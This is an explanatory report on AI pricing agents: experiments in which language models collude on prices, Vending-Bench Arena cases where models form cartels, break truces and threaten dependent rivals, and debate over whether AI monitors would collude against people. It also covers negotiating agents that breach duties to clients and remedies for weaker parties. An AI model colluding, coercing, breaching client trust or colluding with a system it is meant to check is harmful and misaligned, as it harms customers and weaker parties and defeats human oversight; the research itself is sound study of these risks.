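The formula assumes that sellers understand that undercutting will be punished. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the last round. It tries random prices at first and gradually settles on the prices that have worked best. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the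 competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it for several rounds before both returned to the high price.

Researchers doubted that pricing programs would collude in real markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions two practical barriers, the long training that such programs often need and the risk that competitors will exploit them. One team using the same procedure trained its programs until their best choices had not changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Other economists argued that some of the apparent collusion came from programs that stopped experimenting too early.

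Language models avoid the first barrier because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy set one firm's price, saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself between rounds. The researchers prompted each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation.

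The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given either prompt set prices above the competitive level, but those given the profit prompt charged clearly more. Their prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

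In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt test with GPT-5.2. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, in units where each product costs 1 to make.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 with the prompt about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One monopolist owning both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

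The newer model is far more capable, and its customers still paid about a fifth more than under competition.

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up by resetting earlier games to a particular round and replacing an agent's notes. A note about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 0.04 on average, and a note about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not give their real reasons. But the effect is small, and the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, so fear of price wars explains only part of the behaviour.

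In theory, telling the agents to prefer early profits to late ones should weaken a cartel, but the average price stayed at 1.69. These agents also wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the model take it into account more, even though the prompt played down its importance.

A shopkeeper who wanted to avoid collusion would therefore struggle to check a prompt for it. She might ask the model directly, and GPT-4's response to that question was that it would not help anyone collude.

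### Does a capability gap break a cartel?

All of this cooperation was between copies of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested differences between agents one at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were prompted to value later profits almost as much as present ones, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
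|---|---|
| Two patient agents with 32 billion parameters | 22% |
| One with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| One patient language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

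A difference in size hardly lowered the price, although the unequal pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the equal pair. In a typical run, the larger model led the cartel by holding its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. Once the smaller model was charging between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one dropped to $1.75 to win more customers without starting a price war, and it took a larger share of the market. This is only one run, and the two models are close relatives, so it is weak evidence of what happens across a wide gap.

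Unequal information did more to keep prices down. One agent could not see its rival's prices, so it could not detect cheating, and it ignored the rival's attempts to raise prices. The better-informed rival eventually undercut it by about five cents. The inequality helped buyers because it kept the sellers from coordinating.

Impatience can't explain why the five sellers never reached stable collusion in 1,000 rounds, because under the formula above a discount factor of 0.95 would support collusion among twenty. More likely, the agents could not agree on a price. Their written reasoning became more defensive as the number of rivals grew.

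In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents settled on a price 57 per cent above the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, the price fell to 29 per cent below the competitive level. Firms could apparently stop this kind of collusion with a one-sentence instruction, but those that profit from it have little reason to add one.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers compete for 200 rounds using a mix of the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where zero is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit.

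| Sellers | Share of the gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

Despite the negative figure for GPT, buyers lost as well as sellers in most of those runs, because prices drifted far above the monopoly price. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices were also above the monopoly price of 2.05, because every seller kept its opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation as stable cooperation.

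Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Gemini always set the highest opening price and stopped cutting while its price was still high, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. In the market with one seller from each model, prices ended close to the competitive level. This result is the best supported, because the effects of the individual two-model mixtures were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

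The model that kept the price up profited less than its rival. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and captured 59 per cent of the gain, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and captured 87 per cent. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts, so DeepSeek could keep undercutting it. Leading a cartel is therefore profitable only if the leader can discipline its followers or, like the larger DeepSeek model, undercut them. Lee chose models of roughly similar scale, so the experiment compares pricing behaviour more than capability.

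### Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. In a market run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents can also email each other. In the basic test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, haggling with suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade and send each other money. The prompt includes a threat to shut down agents that underperform, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

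Models from several companies have agreed on prices in the Arena. The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement early in 2026. According to Andon Labs, when a rival was running out of stock, Opus 4.6 noted that it could profit from the rival's need and sold it goods at a large markup.

Control over supply can be more powerful than a price agreement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes that model threatening to cut off such a customer's supply. The threat resembles the valve maker's demand on the factory, except that the model had arranged the dependence beforehand, which makes the threat more likely to count as coercion on Zimmerman's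 test.

Models differ considerably in how readily they collude. When Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to start a price agreement. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models but performed worse at the business. If companies choose agents by profit alone, models that collude less may lose customers.

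The agreements often broke down. In a round in July 2026, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). By giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin, it could take its rivals' customers. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had recognised that price-fixing might be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

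The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in the round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Kimi broke the fewest truces and earned the least. The other two may have exploited its good faith, or it may have run its business worse, and one round can't separate the two explanations. The Arena does show that when their instructions reward only money, leading models will propose and join a cartel without being told to. It shows little about how much customers lose, since they are simulated too.

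### Would AI systems side with one another against people?

A cartel of AI sellers harms people as customers, but Yudkowsky expects a much broader harm. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that if there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could read each other's code to confirm that a promise would be kept. People could not join because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

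He applied this to using one AI system to check another's work. Suppose one system designs a machine and a second must approve it. The designer could hide a plan in the design that would give each system half of everything, and that the second system can recognise but people cannot. The second system would then gain by approving the design, even though the two systems want quite different things. If this is right, adding more systems to watch each other gives no protection once they are capable enough.

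The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people could use many systems that differ in their training, knowledge and tasks, and that collusion among them would be fragile. Developers can limit what the systems remember and how they communicate, and can give them jobs that end after a single answer, so that they can't build up trust. They can also reward a system for exposing the others. A plot among many systems can fail if just one reports it, and a system deciding whether to join can't rule out that the others are part of a test.

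Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a plot, independently of the others. The chance that none of them reports it is 35 per cent with ten systems and about half a per cent with fifty. But if all fifty are copies of one model, whatever leads one to stay silent will probably silence the rest, and the chance that none reports the plot could be close to 90 per cent. Drexler's argument therefore depends on real diversity among the systems. AI companies often train on similar text by similar methods, so systems with different names may be less independent than they appear.

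The pricing experiments give some support to each side. Agents of different sizes kept a cartel going, but a language model and a Q-learning program did not. In the Arena, the agents readily made and broke agreements. But none of these agents could verify another's code, so their broken promises don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about systems that can. Drexler's conditions were missing too, because the Arena agents dealt with each other for a simulated year and could write to each other freely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an unauthorised attack on another company.

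AI systems may favour their own kind without any agreement to do so. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, where a person had written one description and a language model the other. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. The models gained nothing and didn't coordinate, so this isn't collusion, and they may simply have preferred a familiar style. But if a shop's purchasing agent has this bias, a craftsman who writes his own advertisement could sell less than one who pays for an AI system to write it.

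*Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) on a case in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This harms consumers even though the platforms and sellers have no explicit agreement.

There is less evidence that a preference for similar systems strengthens cartels. In one study, language models choosing whom to link to in a network preferred models like themselves. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

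### What competition law covers

Competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion. In the Arena, agents promised each other a price floor by email. If they had been acting for real companies, those emails would be ordinary evidence of an agreement. Two shops whose separate programs each learn to keep prices high have probably broken no law in the United States, although their customers may pay as much as they would under an agreement.

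Shared pricing software falls between these cases. Using the same program as a competitor is not illegal in itself, but a supplier that pools its clients' private data can coordinate them much as a cartel's organiser would. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over this kind of information sharing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to recommend current rents. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell sharply when one agent could no longer see the other's, which supports this approach. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further and expressly covers using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

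Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has also warned companies that they can't blame their software, saying in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company is in a weak position if nobody there understands how its prices are set. But the speech does not remove the need to prove an agreement, so the legal gap for independent algorithms remains as of late 2026.

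Closing this gap would be difficult. In Lee's markets, the seller that raised the price gained less than the sellers that followed it. Punishing the leader would therefore miss the sellers that profited most, and punishing the seller that gained most would penalize a firm that never raised its price. Rules against collusion also can't cover the fast and slow sellers in Brown and MacKay's model, who only respond to each other. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat this as a separate harm to consumers that calls for its own policy response.

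## Whether wider cooperative skill protects weaker parties

People who get better at cooperating can use that skill to harm outsiders, as cartels do. Dafoe and colleagues still expect that large, widely distributed gains in cooperative skill will tend to make people better off overall, a claim they call the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. They offer it as a starting point for research and ask whether it depends on how power and skill are distributed. The answer matters for weaker parties because they can end up worse off even when people gain overall.

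### Three arguments for the hypothesis

Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate and harms outsiders only as a side effect. They think it plausible that the benefits will often be larger if many people gain cooperative skill.

This argument depends on who gets to take part. Dafoe and colleagues themselves mention criminals who use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to deal with each other, and countries that threaten their rivals by becoming more united. Spreading the skill makes more people able to join agreements, but others still have to invite them, and productive people prefer productive partners. The argument also rests on a comparison with having no agreement. The lathe buyer who gained $15 did better than with no deal, but $5 worse than when the workshop had a less skilled agent.

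Another argument is that gains in coercive skill cancel out when all sides make them, just as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up, the argument goes, so each party has a reason to help others learn to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues say this cancelling works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. They expect that gains in destructive ability will often cancel too, because each side deters the other, as nuclear powers do.

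Suppose the stronger side has 10 points of coercive skill and the weaker side has 4, and the stronger takes $1 from the weaker for each point of difference, for a total of $6. Better cooperation then brings each side an extra $4, while their coercive skills change in one of three ways.

| Change in coercive skill | Skill afterwards (stronger, weaker) | Amount taken | Weaker side's overall change |
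|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 5 points | 15, 9 | $6 | +$4 |
| Both gain 50 per cent | 15, 6 | $9 | +$1 |
| Only the stronger gains 5 points | 15, 4 | $11 | −$1 |

The gains cancel only if both sides improve by the same amount. A technology that helps people in proportion to what they can already do widens the gap, even if everyone has it. Similarly, deterrence protects only those who can retaliate, so the restraint that nuclear powers show each other does little to protect a country without nuclear weapons.

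The last argument is historical. Single cells combined into organisms, individuals into colonies, and tribes into cities and states, from which Dafoe and colleagues infer that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. But a structure can last without treating its members well. Most worker ants never reproduce, and the Roman Empire outlasted most of its rivals while keeping a large part of its population enslaved. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups probably drove these transitions. If so, the effect on weaker parties includes what happened to the groups that lost.

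### Skills that serve both cooperation and coercion

Wider cooperative skill would be more likely to protect weaker parties if agents could learn to cooperate without learning to coerce. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that they can. An agent that understands what others need also knows where they are vulnerable. If it can send messages that others believe, it can deceive them more easily, and if it can commit itself, its threats become as credible as its promises. Cooperation also often needs some coercion. For example, people can rely on a contract partly because a court will punish whoever breaks it.

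The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, extends this to every ability that gives an agent influence over others. It recommends developing the safer abilities first, but says that nobody yet has a clear answer to what this would mean in practice.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest some abilities that may help cooperation more than coercion. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, because an agent can ignore them if listening doesn't benefit it. This assumes that the agent can tell when to ignore them. People in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims, so a weaker party might keep listening even when it is harmed by doing so. Contracts are a better candidate because they need both parties to agree, whereas an extorter can commit to a threat without the other party's consent. Even so, someone with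 no alternative may sign a bad contract.

### Unequal access to agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people have unequal access to AI agents. It distinguishes between whether people can use an agent at all, how good their agents are, and how many they can run. Having more agents can partly make up for lower quality, although very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work.

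*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which numbers or speed would matter. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose in the evening, and cancel the rest. Anyone who phoned for a table that afternoon would find the restaurants full.

Hammond and colleagues warn of a world in which "might makes right" because stronger agents can persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones. In early 2025, they thought access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other internet services, but they expected money to buy better performance more directly as models used more computing power on each answer. The bargaining experiments only partly support this, because a better model got better terms but paying for the same model to reason longer did not reliably improve them.

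Agents could also narrow existing gaps between stronger and weaker parties. Sharp and colleagues suggest that cheap agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and fill in the forms that keep poorer people from claiming benefits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that personal agents could reduce the great power online platforms already have over their users. A customer who now pays whatever a shop charges might gain from even a mediocre agent, provided the shop doesn't respond by getting a much better one.

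### What each remedy can secure

The proposed remedies protect different things, and each has its own costs.

| Remedy | What it can give the weaker party | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable agent | Equal skill, but not equal time or alternatives | Taxpayers or users |
| Disclosure of agent quality | A warning before the deal | Developers, then their customers |
| Automatic checks | No deal worse than none | The user, through some lost deals |
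| Bargaining rules | Protection from a particular tactic | The stronger side, and both if they miss gains |
| Partner choice | A way to avoid known exploiters | Those exploited before others learn |
| Coalitions | A refusal that hurts the other side | Members who hold out |
| Legal limits on terms | Minimum terms, if a deal still happens | Sellers, and buyers they turn away |
| Agents that deal fairly | A better share | The stronger side's client |

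### Comparable agents and disclosure

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could provide these agents itself or subsidise private ones. A single public provider might lock people in and weaken competition, and there is no agreed standard for how good the agents would have to be.

The supply-contract experiments suggest that giving weaker parties the same model as their counterparts would help less than it seems. When a seller switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the buyer lost part of her share, and she won back less than half of that loss by switching too. The better model was evidently more useful for selling than for buying in this setting.

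Upgrades can also waste money. Suppose two parties split $100 equally, and either can pay $5 for an agent that wins an extra $10 from the other. Each is better off buying the upgrade whether or not the other does, but if both buy it, each gets $45 instead of $50. A party that can't afford the upgrade gets $40 if the other buys it. A subsidy would protect that party, but the fees would go to AI companies for skills that largely cancel out.

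The Agentic Web paper mentions another proposal, giving agents credentials so that people's agents deal only with others of similar capability. This would keep weak agents away from strong ones, but the weak agents could miss gains that a strong partner would find. Those gains can be large in complicated bargains such as the job offer in *PieArena*.

Telling people how well their agent bargains could address the problem in Project Deal, where people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But none of these bargaining experiments showed people a rating and let them switch agents, so there is no direct evidence that it would help. A single score could also mislead, because some models bargain well in one role and badly in the other, so an accurate label would need a separate score for each role.

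A user who sees a low score on the label can get a better agent or negotiate herself, but if the other side also sees the score, it can tell whom to exploit. Hammond and colleagues propose that agents carry IDs to help with monitoring and trust. Such an ID could do harm if it revealed an agent's weaknesses.

### Automatic checks and bargaining rules

A program that blocks losing deals is the simplest protection. The prompts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* told agents not to accept a contract that would lose them money, but the weakest tier of models often did so anyway. Buyers made this mistake in 5.1 per cent of negotiations and sellers in 1.4 per cent. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate what it can earn from the goods when demand is uncertain. The paper recommends an automatic profit check but does not test one.

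Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested a similar safeguard. He had 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client against a scripted opponent. The client set a limit, kept some facts confidential and wanted to approve certain deals first. The models broke at least one duty to the client in 48 per cent of the agreements they reached.

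For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu added code that checked every binding step. The code stopped nearly all unauthorised deals, but the share of negotiations that the agent handled correctly did not rise significantly. The agent still revealed its client's limit to the other side, because the code did not check the agent's messages.

Disclosing the client's limit hurts the client when the opponent uses it. A simple rule-based program got an average of 70 per cent of the gain available to a faithful agent. When the program also stated its client's limit, the opponent offered exactly that much and the gain fell to zero. A check on deals therefore guarantees only the security level. To keep a share of the surplus, the client also needs an agent that can keep the limit secret. Liu notes that his opponent was harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

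The same program handled 92 per cent of scenarios correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the best language model. Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were generated, which gave it an advantage. Still, the result suggests that a weak party can protect itself with a few firm rules, such as never stating its limit and asking before it exceeds its authority. Rules can also be too strict. Instructions from another benchmark reduced Qwen3.5-9B's breaches but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent.

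A marketplace can instead restrict what the stronger side does. Limits on message length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the persuasion experiments. A stricter rule would allow only numerical offers, with no conversation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested this with the same model as buyer and seller. The buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini, but the change favoured sellers with Google's two stronger models. Banning conversation therefore doesn't reliably protect either role, and the test did not pair strong agents with weak ones.

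Such a rule can also destroy surplus. If the lathe agents had been limited to exchanging prices, the stronger one could not have asked when the buyer needed the machine. A form with a field for the delivery date would solve that problem, but whoever designs the form has to know in advance which terms matter.

### Partner choice and coalitions

Someone who can switch partners needs these rules less. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained selfish agents on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, every agent could see the others' last moves and choose a partner. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents soon learned to defect.

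Being able to choose partners didn't help at first. After about 2,500 episodes of training, the agents had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and defect against them, and the victims couldn't refuse to play. Later, agents learned to retaliate, and exploitation fell. By about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

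This is good evidence that choosing partners can sustain cooperation among equals. But Anastassacos and colleagues gave all their agents the same abilities, and agents may avoid a weak partner simply because it has less to offer. The agents also saw each other's last moves, whereas a customer seldom knows how a seller treated the previous one. Agents that cooperated early also lost out while the others were still learning.

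Language models may choose partners badly even when they have information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the models typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps trying the less familiar option did much better. An agent's owner could therefore have a simple program choose the agent's partners and use the language model only for the conversation.

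A party that can't find a better partner may still be able to join others in refusing bad terms. Suppose a landlord rents out twenty flats at $1,000 a month and wants $100 more for each. Two new tenants come looking at the end of each month. If one tenant leaves, her flat is empty for a month, which costs him $1,000, but the higher rent earns him an extra $1,100 over the rest of the year, so he can afford to lose her. If all twenty leave together, he needs ten months to fill the flats. Over the year, he then loses an average of $5,500 per flat while they are empty and gains only $650 from the higher rent.

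Agents could make such coalitions easier to organise, since they can easily contact hundreds of people. But the tenants need somewhere to live while the flats stand empty, and each would be tempted to accept the increase if the others held out. Competition law may also treat some groups of buyers as cartels. The experimental evidence so far is discouraging, because coalitions sometimes increased the stronger agents' advantage in the preliminary many-player games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. Those agents formed coalitions for their own benefit, so the result doesn't rule out that weaker parties could use coalitions too.

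### Legal limits

The law can set minimum terms that bargaining cannot remove. If it capped the price of lathes at $140, the buyer who values early delivery at $160 would gain at least $20. But if a foreign buyer offered $150, the workshop might sell to them instead and leave him with nothing. A rule setting each side's share of the surplus would be harder to enforce, because a court would have to learn both sides' private price limits.

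Existing rules may also be poorly suited to negotiations between agents. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts covers only terms that the parties have not individually negotiated, and it generally exempts the price from review if the contract states it clearly. A seller might argue that a term was individually negotiated because the customer's agent haggled over it, even if the agent did so badly.

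Sharp and colleagues see a more general problem in that courts look for a clearly defined wrong, while a person with a weaker agent may lose a dollar or two on each of a thousand deals without being wronged in any of them. Hammond and colleagues add that it is often unclear who would be liable for harm an agent causes, because neither its user nor its developer may have intended or foreseen it.

### Agents that deal fairly

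Developers could instead train agents not to take too much from weaker parties, but the agents' clients would then lose money. If the workshop's agent sells the lathe for $130 instead of $145 so that both sides gain $30, the workshop earns $15 less.

In American law, a human agent must act loyally for the client's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that AI agents should be trained to be just as loyal, except where that would break the law. One of its examples is a platform that instructs a customer's agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A developer who built fairness into an agent without telling clients would have better motives, but would still cost them money without their knowledge.

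Loyalty to a client conflicts much less with honesty than with generosity. A client isn't entitled to have an agent lie or make illegal threats for her, and Liu includes making no false claims to others in the agent's duties. An agent can therefore refuse to deceive and still be completely loyal. Clients can also authorise generosity, as some Project Deal employees did when they asked their agents to be nice.

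Agents that are generous to everyone would not reliably help the weaker party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a tension between loyalty to the client and helpfulness to whoever the agent is talking to. In Liu's tests, models revealed their client's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. When a poorer person's agent reveals that limit, the stronger side benefits. A fair agent would have to recognise which side is weaker, and a strong opponent has an incentive to pretend to be the weaker one.

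Hammond and colleagues report that simulated agents averse to inequality cooperated better in social dilemmas. But they doubt that changing agents' goals will work when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. If every agent splits the surplus evenly, a person who has the stronger agent in half her deals and the weaker one in the other half loses $15 as often as she gains it. A company that always has the stronger agent loses $15 every time, so it would look for an agent that keeps more of the surplus. A rule that bound all developers would remove that option, and the company would lose the $15 whichever agent it chose.
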